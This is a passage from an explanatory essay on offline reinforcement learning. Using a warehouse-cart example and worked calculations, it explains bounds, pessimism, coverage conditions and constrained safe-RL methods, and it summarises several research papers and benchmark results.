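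A bound of 1.5 percent is weak when the harm is severe. The value of 1.8 for going fast with the operator is correct only if the logged frequencies are exact. If 1.5 percent of fast runs ended in a fall instead of an arrival, each of those would earn −100 instead of 2, and the value would drop to about 0.3, below the 1 for going slowly. The warehouse would need about 380 fast runs without a fall before the 95 percent bound was low enough for going fast to have the higher value.

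The rule fails if the trials are not independent. Suppose the 200 fast runs took place on ten days, and on some days the floor is so slippery that every fast cart falls. The log then contains only ten independent trials, one for each day, and up to 26 percent of days could be that bad. Similarly, patients who received the same batch of a drug may not be independent trials.

The 3/n bound also fails if people miss some of the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If staff notice only half of all accidents, the bound doubles to 6/n. If a study follows patients for only a month, it gives no bound on the risk of a side effect that takes a year to appear.

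Conditions can also change, and a new policy may change them. Suppose one fast cart in 100 carried a load heavy enough to make the cart fall every time. A log of 200 fast runs would have a 13 percent chance of including no such cart, and the resulting fall rate of 1 percent is within the bound. But a policy that sent mostly heavy carts down fast would lose most of the carts it sent that way.

Checking many hazards also weakens the bound. If an analyst calculates a 95 percent bound for each of 20 hazards, up to one bound could be wrong on average. For all 20 to hold together with 95 percent confidence, each bound must be about 6/n.

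### The best and worst that could happen

If nobody took an action, the log is equally likely whatever that action's risk, so no number of runs can provide an estimate of the risk. An analyst can still report every value that is consistent with the log and some stated assumptions, which statisticians call *partial identification*. Khan and colleagues apply it to the part of a target policy's value that comes from actions the log never contains, and estimate the rest by weighting the records. The simplest assumption is that every outcome of an unlogged action lies between a worst value ℓ and a best value u. If the target policy takes unlogged actions with probability m, they contribute between m × ℓ and m × u to its value. These limits are called *Manski bounds*, after the economist Charles Manski, who published them in 1990.

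For the cart without an operator, the logged part is worth 1.8, the policy reaches the edge in a tenth of its runs, and carrying on there earns between −100 and 2. Always going fast is therefore worth between

1.8 + 0.1 × (−100) = −8.2 and 1.8 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.0.

Going slowly is worth 1, which is inside this range. If p is the chance of a fall at the edge, going fast is worth 2 − 10.2p, so it is better than going slowly only if p is below about 0.098. The company therefore only needs to know whether p is above or below that value. If an engineer could establish that p is at most 0.05, the range would shrink to between 1.49 and 2.0, and going fast would be better.

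The width of the range is m × (u − ℓ), here 0.1 × 102 = 10.2. The range narrows if carts enter the gap less often, but not if the log gains more records of the same kind. If one fast cart in 1,000 slid to the edge instead of one in ten, the range would run from about 1.9 to 2.0, and going fast would be better on average even if every cart that slid fell. This holds as long as fewer than about one fast cart in 100 slides. A company that also limits the number of falls needs a separate range for how often carts fall, which in the original example is between 0 and 10 percent of runs.

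The worst outcome is also an assumption, because a log without accidents contains no evidence about how bad an accident would be. If a falling cart could injure someone below, and the company scored that at −1,000, the lower bound would be −98.2 and the break-even value of p about 0.01. The bounds also have sampling error. The analyst estimates how often fast carts slide from 20 slides in 200 runs, which gives the earlier lower bound of −8.2 a standard error of about 2.2. Khan and colleagues point to established methods for adding this uncertainty to Manski bounds.

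Knowing the direction in which outcomes change can narrow the range of possible outcomes, but often only by limiting how good they could be. In an example from Khan and colleagues, an analyst may be confident that patients with higher medical risk scores do no better on average. The survival rate of untreated patients who are mildly ill is then an upper limit on the rate for untreated patients who are severely ill. That limit could help the analyst reject a policy of withholding treatment, but showing that a policy is safe requires a lower limit. A lower limit would have to come from records of situations more dangerous than those missing from the log, which careful operators rarely produce.

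### Bounds that assume smoothness

A floor can come from the smoothness assumption that Ma and colleagues made about people whom trimming had removed, that outcomes change by at most L per unit of distance between situations. Khan and colleagues apply it where the behavior policy's probability is exactly zero. Let μ(x) be the average outcome of an action in situation x, which the analyst estimates wherever the log contains that action. In a situation x inside the gap, the average outcome lies between

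lower(x) = the larger of ℓ and max over logged x′ of [μ(x′) − L × distance(x, x′)]

and

upper(x) = the smaller of u and min over logged x′ of [μ(x′) + L × distance(x, x′)].

Each logged situation gives a lower bound that falls by L for every unit of distance from it, and the highest of these bounds applies. Averaging the bounds over the target policy's visits to the gap gives bounds on the unknown part of its value. Situations inside the gap never tighten each other's bounds, because a path to a logged situation through another situation in the gap is at least as long as the direct path. An analyst can therefore calculate the bounds from pairs of situations, without solving a large optimisation problem.

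The table gives the lowest possible value of always going fast without the operator, for different distances between the edge and the nearest logged position where a fast cart kept going.

| Distance from the nearest record | L = 5 per metre | L = 50 per metre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.75 | −0.5 |
| 1 m | 1.5 | −3.0 |
| 2 m | 1.0 | −8.0 |
| 5 m | −0.5 | −8.2 |
| 25 m | −8.2 | −8.2 |

The highest possible value is 2.0 in every row. Once L times the distance reaches 102, the smoothness assumption adds nothing and the result is the Manski bound.

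Khan and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets that they turned into logs with known answers. One was a standard yeast classification dataset with 1,299 records, eight features and four classes. The action was to guess a record's class, and a correct guess scored 1. The target policy guessed according to a fitted model's probabilities. The behavior policy did the same but never guessed a class with a probability below 5 percent. The researchers drew 10,000 samples of each size and counted how often the interval contained the true value, allowing an error of 0.01.

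| Assumed L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit (Manski) | 75% | 96% | 99% |

With L at 1 or 2, the fitted outcomes in larger samples changed faster than the assumption allowed, so the method returned no interval. A log can rule out a value of L in this way, but only from the situations it covers. The log did not rule out an L of 5, but that is a weak assumption here, because the outcome of one record puts no limit on the outcome of another that differs from it by 0.2 in a single feature. At 1,000 records, even the Manski bounds missed the true value a quarter of the time, although their assumption was true by construction. The intervals leave out sampling error in the logged part, so they are not 95 percent confidence intervals. In a simplified version of the test, with L at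 1, an earlier method gave intervals 43 to 58 percent wider.

The other dataset recorded clicks on news articles on Yahoo's front page in May 2009. The site had chosen articles at random, so Khan and colleagues could check their estimates. From one hour of data they built a cautious log of 10,086 visits, in which users who seemed unlikely to click saw only articles that were expected to do well. They evaluated policies that showed all the articles to more of those users. The interval with L at 1 was 91.5 percent narrower than the Manski interval when 4.3 percent of visits lacked overlap, and 73.5 percent narrower when 16.8 percent did. A fitted model that made no allowance for the missing overlap overestimated the click rate. With larger values of L, the intervals consistently intersected the 95 percent confidence interval from the random data.

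Like Ma and colleagues, Khan and colleagues vary L instead of fixing it in advance, to see how smooth outcomes must be to guarantee that a policy performs as well as required. For example, one of the Yahoo policies had a guaranteed click rate of at least 4.5 percent as long as L was no more than 0.5.

Describing the situation with more features makes the bounds much harder to estimate. With d features and n data points, the squared error of the best possible estimate shrinks in the worst case roughly as n^(−2/(d+2)). Halving that error takes about 11 times as much data with the five features of the Yahoo users, and about 24 million times as much with the 47 measurements in the sepsis log.

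### Cliffs and lethal doses

Smoothness is a reasonable assumption about clicks, and outcomes did not change abruptly at the border of either test log. But a careful operator's log often ends just where outcomes get worse. A doctor, for example, stops raising a dose before it becomes dangerous. The slopes within such a log are therefore a poor guide to L.

There is something to be said for smoothness even so, because averages change more gradually than individual outcomes. Each patient may have a sharp lethal dose, but the dose differs between patients, so the death rate rises gradually. This helps less than it seems to. Suppose lethal doses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 mg and a standard deviation of 10 mg, and that doctors never give more than 70 mg. At 70 mg about 0.13 percent of patients die, and each extra milligram adds about 0.044 percentage points. An analyst who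 used that slope as L would conclude that at most 1.5 percent of patients would die at 100 mg. In fact half would, because the curve is 90 times steeper there. (Distance here is between doses, not between patients, so the analyst is assuming smoothness over actions.)

Averaging helps even less at the loading dock. If the recorded position of a cart is wrong by up to 10 cm in either direction, the average reward falls from 2 to −100 over 20 cm, a slope of 510 per metre. An analyst who knows about the drop could instead add a feature for whether there is floor ahead, and assume smoothness only among positions with floor ahead. But no logged cart kept going where the floor ended, so the lower bound for such a position is again the Manski bound.

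### What a model of outcomes buys

A *parametric model* assumes the form of the relationship between situations and outcomes, such as a straight line, and leaves only a few numbers to estimate. If the form is right, the analyst gets a single estimate instead of a range, even for situations far from the data. A straight line through the cart's rewards would predict a reward of 2 at the edge, but the log supports that prediction no more than it supports a neural network's.

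Orihara, Komukai and Li (2026), in *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap*, extrapolate the effect from a series of weighted estimates. They give a person with propensity score e(x) the weight (e(x)(1 − e(x)))^β. With β at 1 these are overlap weights, and with β at 0 everyone counts equally. They want the estimate at 0, but it is unstable, so they estimate the effect at several larger values of β, fit a polynomial to these estimates and extend it back to 0.

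This would work well for the warehouse with light and heavy loads, where a policy of always going fast sends half of all carts to the edge. The weighted share reaching the edge is 0.165 at a β of 0.75, 0.253 at 0.5 and 0.368 at 0.25. A quadratic curve through these three points gives 0.51 at 0, close to the true 0.50. The extrapolation works because the log contains 20 heavy carts that went fast. A situation where the action has probability zero gets no weight at any positive β, so it doesn't affect the curve.

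### Errors that multiply

When a policy makes many decisions, even a correct model may not be enough to estimate the policy's value from a log. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied a seemingly favorable case in which the value of every policy is an exactly linear function of d known features and the log covers all the features as evenly as possible. Ordinary regression would need only a moderate number of records for one decision, but they proved that for H decisions any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error.

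The proof constructs a problem in which each step has d/2 ordinary states that the log covers and one special state that it never contains. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features, divided by √(d/2). Because values are linear in the features, an error in the ordinary states' values becomes √(d/2) times as large in the special state. One of the two actions always leads to the special state, so the error grows by the same factor with each earlier step.

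Only the last-step rewards in the log are informative, and each is 1 or −1. In one version of the problem, their average is exactly 0 and the policy is worth 0. In the other, their average is (d/2)^(−H/2) and the policy is worth 1. With 20 features (d) and ten decisions (H), the learner would have to distinguish an average of 0.00001 from 0, which takes about ten billion records.

Wang and colleagues describe two conditions that avoid this. The first is that the target policy leads to situations that resemble the logged ones at every step. Their error bound contains a factor for the mismatch at each decision, and these factors multiply, so ten factors of 1.1 give 2.6, while ten factors of 2 give 1,024. The second is *completeness*, which requires that working back one step from any estimate the model can represent gives another function it can represent. Making a model more flexible doesn't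 necessarily help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* points out that a richer set of functions can violate completeness more severely.

The difficulty remains even when the log contains no noise. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2020) lets the learner see the exact reward and transition probabilities at every point in the log, and lets a helper who knows the type of problem choose the best points in advance. When decisions go on indefinitely and later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the number of points required can still grow roughly as (1/(1 − γ))^d, where d is the number of features. With ten features and a γ of 0.99, Zanette's bound for evaluating a policy is about 170 million points.

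In one of Zanette's examples, all the uncertain reward lies in a tiny region of the possible actions, which could be any of exponentially many regions. The learner can locate this region from logged transitions, but by then it can't collect reward data there. A learner that can choose its next trial needs to try only d + 1 policies to find the best policy.

### What later results require

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute these results to poor coverage. A log can cover every feature while missing important states, as in the construction by Wang and colleagues. In Zanette's problems, no log could cover what every policy does. But Foster and colleagues proved that even good coverage isn't sufficient. In their example, the ratio C between any policy's visits and the log's is at most 16, and the learner knows that every policy's value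 function is one of two functions. The number of records needed still grows with the cube root of the number of states, because the log includes states that no policy can reach and the learner can't tell them apart from the states that matter.

That log consists of separate steps. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk and Weisz, 2024) showed that complete runs remove the exponential requirement for finding a good policy, if every policy's values are linear and the log covers what every policy would do. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) showed the same for evaluating a given policy, provided the analyst also knows the behavior policy. It also reduced the number of runs needed to find a good policy to about C³H⁷d³/ε², where ε is the acceptable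 error.

A polynomial bound can still be very large. With a C of 2, ten features, ten decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and an acceptable error of 1, that formula gives 80 billion runs, before constants and logarithmic factors. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so real problems may need far fewer runs.

These methods needed few enough records in theory, but nobody had shown how to find a policy with a practical amount of computation. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, 2026) does this with one regression per decision, working backwards from the last. The method uses the rewards that followed in the log where the estimated values of the actions are too close to tell apart, and a cautious estimate elsewhere.

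All three results require the log to cover every policy, which a careful operator's log does not do. Covering only the best policy is a more realistic requirement, but *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that it isn't sufficient, even with completeness and only four candidate value functions. The number of records needed can still grow with the square root of the number of states when the best action is only slightly better than the next. Learning becomes feasible under further conditions, such as a clear gap between the best action and the rest, or a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

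The cart example shows why even this weaker form of coverage is hard to verify. The log covers the best policy if the edge is a loading dock, but not if it is a painted line, where the best policy is to go fast and carry on. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on p.

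## What does pessimism guarantee?

A learner can use whatever coverage its log has without knowing which policies the log covers. Following the principle of *pessimism*, it estimates the value of each option, subtracts a penalty that is larger the fewer relevant records the log has, and picks the option with the highest result. Many programs that learn by trial and error instead add a bonus to rarely tried actions to encourage trying them. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) turns that bonus into a penalty by changing its sign.

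The penalty matters because the most extreme estimates come from treatments with few recorded uses. Suppose a log contains 10,000 uses of a treatment whose true average score is 0.5, and one use each of ten treatments whose true average is 0. Individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. A learner that picks the treatment with the highest average in the log will choose one of the ten worse treatments in about 39 logs out of 40, because at least one of them will usually get a lucky result. If the learner first subtracts 3/√N from each average, where N is the number of uses, it makes that mistake in about one log in 400. Jin and colleagues call the problem *spurious correlation*, since the same random errors affect both the estimates and the choice.

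### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last decision in a series of H, and they assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1.

1. Set the value of everything after the last decision to 0.
2. For each state and action, use the log to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows.
3. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a). When the log treats every state separately, the penalty is β/√(N(s, a) + 1), where N(s, a) is the number of times the pair occurs at that step and β is a constant.
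4. If the result is below 0, raise it to 0. If it is above the number of decisions left, lower it to that number.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and make that result the value of the state.
6. Move to the decision before and repeat from step 2.

The penalty must be at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and decision at once, with a stated probability such as 95 percent. Jin and colleagues call such a penalty an uncertainty quantifier.

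In the warehouse cart example, the penalty is 5/√N, and any action with no records gets the worst possible value, −100. The table shows the calculation for a cart with its own brake and for one without.

| | With a brake | Without a brake |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the edge | 0 − 5/√20 = −1.12 | Not possible |
| Carrying on at the edge | −100 | −100 |
| Value of the edge | −1.12 | −100 |
| Going fast | 1.8 + 0.1 × (−1.12) − 5/√200 = 1.33 | 1.8 + 0.1 × (−100) − 5/√200 = −8.55 |
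| Going slowly | 1 − 5/√9,800 = 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Choice | Go fast, stop at the edge | Go slowly |

Both choices are sensible. This method copies a worst-case value for the edge back to the top of the ramp, whereas ordinary value learning copies back a guess. Apart from the small penalty for having only 200 fast runs, the value of going fast without a brake is −8.2, the same value that worst-case bounds give without any learning.

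The constant 5 in this penalty is large enough for about 95 percent confidence if the rewards that can follow any logged action span a range of about 3, but the log can't confirm that they do. If a fall were possible after any logged action, the range would be 102 and the constant would have to be about 158. The cart with a brake would then go slowly and give up 0.8 per run. The log would need about 7,500 fast runs, instead of 200, before the cart chose to go fast.

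### Why only one path matters

For a single decision, the proof takes three comparisons. If the penalties are large enough to cover the errors in the estimates, the true value of the chosen option is at least its penalised estimate. That estimate is at least as high as any other option's, because the learner chose the highest. The other option's penalised estimate is at most two penalties below its true value, since the estimate may be too low by one penalty before the learner subtracts another. The chosen option is therefore worse than any other option by at most twice that other option's penalty. This bound doesn't depend on the penalties of the remaining options, however badly the log covers them.

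For a series of decisions, Jin and colleagues split the loss into three parts: errors along the path of the learned policy, errors along the path of the best policy, and any failure to pick the highest-valued action. The algorithm always picks the highest-valued action, so the third part adds nothing. Pessimism removes the first, because the values along the learned policy's path can be too low but not too high. This leaves the errors along the best policy's path:

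loss ≤ 2 × the expected sum of Γ(s, a) over the H decisions, following the best policy.

Jiang and Xie point out that the learned policy can be compared with any policy the log covers well, not just the best one. For the cart with a brake, the learned policy is worth at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 less than always going slowly, so it is worth at least 0.90. It is worth at most 2 × (0.35 + 0.1 × 1.12) = 0.93 less than going fast and braking, which puts its value at 0.87 or more. The learner's own estimate of 1.33 is a better lower bound than either, because a valid pessimistic estimate of a policy's value never exceeds the true value.

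The theorem places almost no conditions on how people chose the logged actions. They could have changed their behavior halfway through, or even picked actions to mislead the learner. But each outcome must depend only on the recorded state and action. Hospital records break this condition if doctors responded to symptoms that nobody wrote down. A count-based penalty does not fix this, because a treatment with 10,000 records gets a small penalty even if confounding makes it look much better than it is.

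### Single-policy coverage

Without pessimism, the usual guarantees need *all-policy coverage*, meaning the log covers what every candidate policy would do. Even someone who designs the log sometimes cannot achieve this. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 decisions, there are about a million paths. However the records are spread, some policy will follow a path that makes up no more than a millionth of them.

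*Single-policy coverage* requires this of only one good policy. For every state and action, the policy's visit frequency divided by the log's, d_π / d_log, must be at most some finite number C. The smallest C that works is 1/0.98, or about 1.02, for the cart that always goes slowly, and 50 for the cart that goes fast and brakes at the edge. For the cart that carries on, the ratio is infinite.

Jiang and Xie give a bound in these terms for a method that compares a finite set of policies using a finite set of candidate value functions. Up to a constant factor, the loss is at most

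V/(1 − γ) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n),

where V is the largest possible total reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, M is the number of pairings of a candidate policy with a candidate value function, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and n is the number of records. Four times as many records halve the bound. A policy with a C of 50 needs about 49 times as many records as one with a C of 1.02 for the same bound.

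Careful operators can often supply this kind of coverage, because their logs contain many records of their own actions. Such coverage can also let a learner outperform the people who produced the log. If they often did something mediocre and sometimes did something excellent, the learner can pick out the excellent actions, provided the log has enough records of them.

No method can do much better in the worst case. With N records of an action, even someone who knew the best policy would estimate the action's effect with an error of about 1/√N, and two options that differ by less than this are hard to tell apart. Jin and colleagues prove a general version for *linear* problems, in which the rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear functions of d known features. For any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a log for which the expected ratio of the algorithm's loss to the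 uncertainty along the best policy's path is at least a fixed constant. The upper bound for pessimism has the same form but is larger by a factor of about d × H, times a logarithmic term. With ten features and ten decisions, the two bounds differ by a factor of at least 100. Using a separate part of the log for each decision reduces the d in this factor to √d.

The earlier exponential lower bounds don't contradict these results. Wang and colleagues assumed only that the values of policies are linear, while Jin and colleagues assume that the workings of the environment are. Liu, Snyder and Wei showed that covering the best policy is not enough for a learner that has candidates only for that policy's values, whereas Jiang and Xie's bound requires the candidates to include the true value function of every policy under consideration. Their bound also requires completeness, but only for the comparison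 policy.

### Pessimism in large problems

Counting works for a cart with three or four combinations of state and action. With camera images or 47 medical measurements, nearly every state is new, so designers need another way to be pessimistic.

| Approach | How the learner applies it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count or ensemble penalties | Subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each value | The uncertainty estimate is large enough for every state and action |
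| Lowered values | Marks down actions that are unlike the logged ones | The program can recognise such actions and marks them down far enough |
| Staying close to the behavior policy | Pays a price for choosing actions that the behavior policy rarely chose | Small departures at each decision don't add up to a large one |
| Version spaces | Judges each policy by the worst explanation that fits the log | The true explanation is among the candidates, and a computer can find the worst one |

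For linear models, the penalty can be based on leverage instead of a count. A common shortcut for neural networks is to apply the linear formula to the features in the network's last layer, but Jiang and Xie note that this breaks the theoretical guarantee. Another option is to train several networks, called an *ensemble*, and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. Networks trained on the same log can make the same mistake, though. They might all predict 2 for carrying on at the edge, which would make the measured uncertainty very low.

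One way to lower values is to train the program to give unlogged actions lower scores than logged ones. A related method, implicit Q-learning, sets the value of each state close to the highest value among the actions people took there, so it never uses the value of an unlogged action.

Keeping the learned policy close to the behavior policy is common because it is easy to add to an existing program. The usual penalty is the logarithm of π(a | s)/b(a | s), where π is the learned policy and b is the behavior policy. Jiang and Xie consider this a weak safeguard. If the learned policy doubles the probability of its actions at each of ten decisions, the ratio for the whole run is 1,024, but the total penalty is only about 6.9. For the cart, the penalty for carrying on at the edge would be infinite if the program used the operator's true probability of allowing it, which is zero. If the program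 estimates that probability from the log, it might get 0.001, and the penalty for always carrying on would be only about 6.9.

Version spaces come closest to a true worst case. The learner keeps every model of the world, or every value function, that fits the log nearly as well as the best one, then looks for the policy whose worst value across all of them is highest. Every probability of a fall at the edge fits the cart's log equally well, so the worst model is the one in which every cart there falls. Jiang and Xie explain that this search involves two opposing optimisations, which are hard to do reliably with neural networks. Practical versions use the step-by-step updates of ordinary value learning instead and lose the guarantee.

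### Return, regret and a reference policy

The methods above maximise the worst possible return. A designer could instead minimise the worst possible *regret*, the gap in return between the learned policy and the best policy for whichever world turns out to be real. The two goals are equivalent when the world is known, but Jiang and Xie show that they can differ under uncertainty.

For a cart without a brake, the choice between maximising the worst return and minimising the worst regret affects safety. Maximising the worst return means always going slowly, which has a worst regret of 1 because the cart could have earned 2 by going fast at the painted line. Minimising the worst regret means going fast in about 9.8 percent of runs, which lowers the worst regret to 0.9. At the loading dock, about one run in 100 would then end in a fall. A company that chose the second method because it sounded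 equally cautious would be accepting those falls to avoid missing an opportunity.

A third option is to maximise the worst-case improvement over a *reference policy*, usually the one already in use. The learned policy is then never worse on average than the reference, as long as the true model is among those the learner considers and the reference policy is among its options. Jiang and Xie suggest that this guarantee could appeal to industry. It would not help a warehouse that removes its operator and has no brake on the cart, because the current policy includes the operator's stops and would no longer be available.

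### What the bound leaves out

The guarantee is relative to the policies that the log covers, so it doesn't ensure any absolute level of safety. If 60 percent of patients died under every treatment that doctors tried, a learned policy could satisfy the guarantee by matching the best of those treatments, and 60 percent would still die. The policy can also miss a much better option. At the painted line, carrying on is safe and going fast earns 2, but a pessimistic cart without a brake goes slowly and earns 1.

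The bound also concerns average return, which can be high even when a policy occasionally leads to disaster. Suppose one fast run in 1,000 ended in a fall even with a brake. The average reward for going fast would drop from 1.8 to about 1.7, still well above the 1 for going slowly, so a learner with perfect knowledge would go fast. If the company finds one fall per 1,000 runs unacceptable, it has to record falls separately from reward and set a limit on them.

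A pessimistic estimate of a cost is an upper bound, so the learner has to add the penalty instead of subtracting it. The log has no falls in 200 fast runs, which is consistent with a fall rate of up to 1.5 percent. If the limit is one fall per 1,000 runs, the learner rejects going fast until the log contains about 3,000 fast runs without a fall. It accepts going slowly, because 9,800 slow runs without a fall give an upper bound of about 0.03 percent. A learner that subtracted the penalty, as it would for a reward, would estimate a fall rate below zero for both speeds and approve both.

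Pessimism also can't rank actions in a state where the log records none. If the log has no records of a cart braking, reversing or doing anything else while tilting with one wheel over the drop, every action there gets the same worst value and the choice between them is arbitrary. In the algorithm from Jin and colleagues, poorly recorded actions can tie with unrecorded ones, because step 4 raises every negative result to 0. Designers can specify a fallback, such as stopping, but they need evidence from outside the log that the fallback is safe in that state.

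The ties can be widespread if the designer uses the penalty from the theorem. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups with 25 possible treatments, which gives 2,500 combinations of group and treatment. If each combination is a feature, with 13 decisions per patient and a constant factor of 1, the general formula for linear problems would require about 150 million records of a combination before its penalised value could rise above 0. The whole log contains only about 250,000 decisions. Using a separate part of the log for each decision lowers the requirement to about 60,000 records, but each part then covers only about 1,500 patients. A penalty designed for separate groups could be far smaller. In practice, designers usually tune the penalty by trial and error, and they need off-policy evaluation to compare the resulting policies, which has its own problems with missing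 data.

If the learner does not cut off low values, a very large penalty instead makes it imitate the people in the logs. The penalty is smallest for the most common action, so when penalties outweigh the differences in value, the learner picks what people did most often in each state, which is safe only if they acted safely.

### Limits on average cost

Constrained methods maximise reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Many use a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on cost that the program raises when the average is above the limit and lowers when it is below.

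Some early guarantees for such methods required all-policy coverage. In safety problems, this would mean that the log had to include every hazardous state and action that any dangerous policy might reach. In 2024, *Safe and Efficient* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues) proved a guarantee that needs coverage only of the best policy within the limit. The paper compares it with four earlier methods, of which two needed all-policy coverage, one worked only for small tables of states, and one had no bound on the number of records.

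The method learns a weight for every logged combination of state and action, equal to how often the new policy should visit it divided by how often it appears in the log. The weights have to describe visits that a real policy could make, so that a cart arrives in a state as often as it leaves, and they have to keep the total cost within the limit. An unlogged action can't get any weight, so the policy never takes one in a state that has some weight. In a state with no weight at all, the policy picks an action at random. The cart would therefore always stop at the edge, but would act at random if it had somehow begun to tilt.

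Zhang and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward and the overshoot of the cost limit both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, provided the program runs for enough steps. The policy may therefore exceed the limit. The method is even optimistic about cost, because it relaxes the limit slightly during training so that random variation in the log doesn't rule out the best policy. An operator who can't accept an overshoot could set a stricter limit than necessary, unless the limit is already zero.

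The theorem can allow a large overshoot. For example, the bound needs about 140 billion records to guarantee an overshoot below 0.01 with 95 percent confidence when the cost per step is between 0 and 1, the weights are at most 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and there are a million pairings of candidate functions. In practice, methods usually need less data than worst-case bounds like this one imply.

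The method did much better than that in a small test. In FrozenLake, a simulated character crosses an eight-by-eight grid to reach a goal and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it falls into a hole. Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit at zero and recorded 200 runs of up to 50 steps. Their method consistently found the best path, even when the logged moves were completely random. An earlier method, COptiDICE, did well when three quarters of the behavior was optimal but failed to learn a safe policy from mostly random logs. The test is easy in one respect, because the grid has only 256 combinations of square and move. A random log of up to 10,000 steps can therefore cover a good path and also show where many of the holes are. A careful operator's log would cover the path but show few of the holes.

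### Limits at every state

A limit on average cost allows some runs to go badly if others go well. Other methods try to keep the policy within the limit at every state. They build on the distinction between feasible and infeasible states.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* presents FOCAL, a method that estimates the future reward and the hazard of every state and action, where hazard means the worst violation still to come. It trains two networks for each estimate, then uses the lower reward estimate and the higher hazard estimate, so it is pessimistic about both. States that break the limit are given a hazard value of 25, and all others −1. FOCAL can learn which of the other states lead to violations only if the log contains some, because otherwise every state in the log has the value −1.

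FOCAL trains its policy to seek reward where the state appears feasible and to reduce hazard where it does not, while staying close to the logged actions. In use, the policy proposes several actions at each step (16 in one set of tests). FOCAL discards those with a hazard estimate above 0 and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it takes the proposed action with the lowest hazard estimate.

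The table compares FOCAL with four other methods on 26 simulated robot and driving tasks from a standard benchmark, whose logs contain both safe and unsafe runs. Returns are scaled so that 0 matches the worst run in the log and 1 matches the best. Costs are shown as multiples of the limit, so a cost of 1 or less counts as safe. CPQ deliberately overestimates the cost of unlogged actions. FISOR is the feasibility-guided diffusion method from 2024.

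| Method | Tasks within the limit | Safety-Gymnasium: return, cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym: return, cost | MetaDrive: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the whole log | 0 of 26 | 0.49, 7.67 | 0.72, 10.58 | 0.40, 3.21 |
| COptiDICE | 2 of 26 | 0.32, 6.96 | 0.55, 7.64 | 0.63, 10.26 |
| CPQ | 12 of 26 | 0.05, 11.51 | 0.32, 5.28 | −0.06, 0.24 |
| FISOR | 26 of 26 | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 |
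| FOCAL | 26 of 26 | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 |

Imitation exceeded the limit on every task because it copied the unsafe runs along with the safe ones. CPQ was safe on all nine driving tasks, but its average return there was lower than that of the worst run in the log. On most of the other tasks it was unsafe and did not perform well, so penalising unlogged actions did not reliably control cost. FOCAL had a higher return than FISOR on 16 of the 26 tasks, but its costs on the driving tasks were nearly three times FISOR's.

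In this table, "safe" means only that the average cost per run stays within a limit, which is 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other two groups. FOCAL aims to respect the limit at every state, but the benchmark doesn't check this. On one task, in which a simulated car has to press buttons, FOCAL's cost of 0.91 amounts to about nine units per run. Its average cost rounded to zero on ten of the 26 tasks. Each figure comes from three trained policies with 20 runs each, and even 60 runs without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of about 5 percent.

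Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, combine reward and safety in a single value. For a state x and a target return z, they define

V(x, z) = the highest value, over all policies, of the smaller of (return − z) and (worst future safety margin),

where the safety margin is negative whenever the policy breaks the limit. V(x, z) is at least 0 exactly when some policy can earn z and stay safe throughout. The program searches for the highest z that meets this condition and then picks actions to achieve it, staying close to the behavior in the log. In the cart's case, it would keep lowering its target until it found one that it could reach without falling.

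A network trained on limited data can learn to ignore z, because z only weakly affects the training signal, and V then measures only safety. To prevent this, Tayal and colleagues train separate estimates of the best return and the best safety margin, and penalise the network whenever V exceeds the smaller of (best return − z) and the best safety margin.

Each method was tested from 500 safe starting points per environment, with five trained policies. On the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, EpiFlow had no violations and the highest return among the methods without violations. By the rule of three, 500 runs without a violation imply with 95 percent confidence that a single policy's violation rate is below about 0.6 percent for starting points like those tested.

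EpiFlow's safety is an empirical result, not a guarantee, because errors in its networks can still lead to violations. The theory also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. That isn't true on the ramp, where one fast cart in ten slides. Tayal and colleagues point out that the worst possible result can't be identified from a log, because each logged step shows only one of the possible results. Some safety violations remained on a hopping robot and on two car tasks. Tayal and colleagues attribute them to a shortage of records close to the safety limit, where small errors led the program to set its target return slightly too high.

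## Is a log that contains only safe behavior enough?

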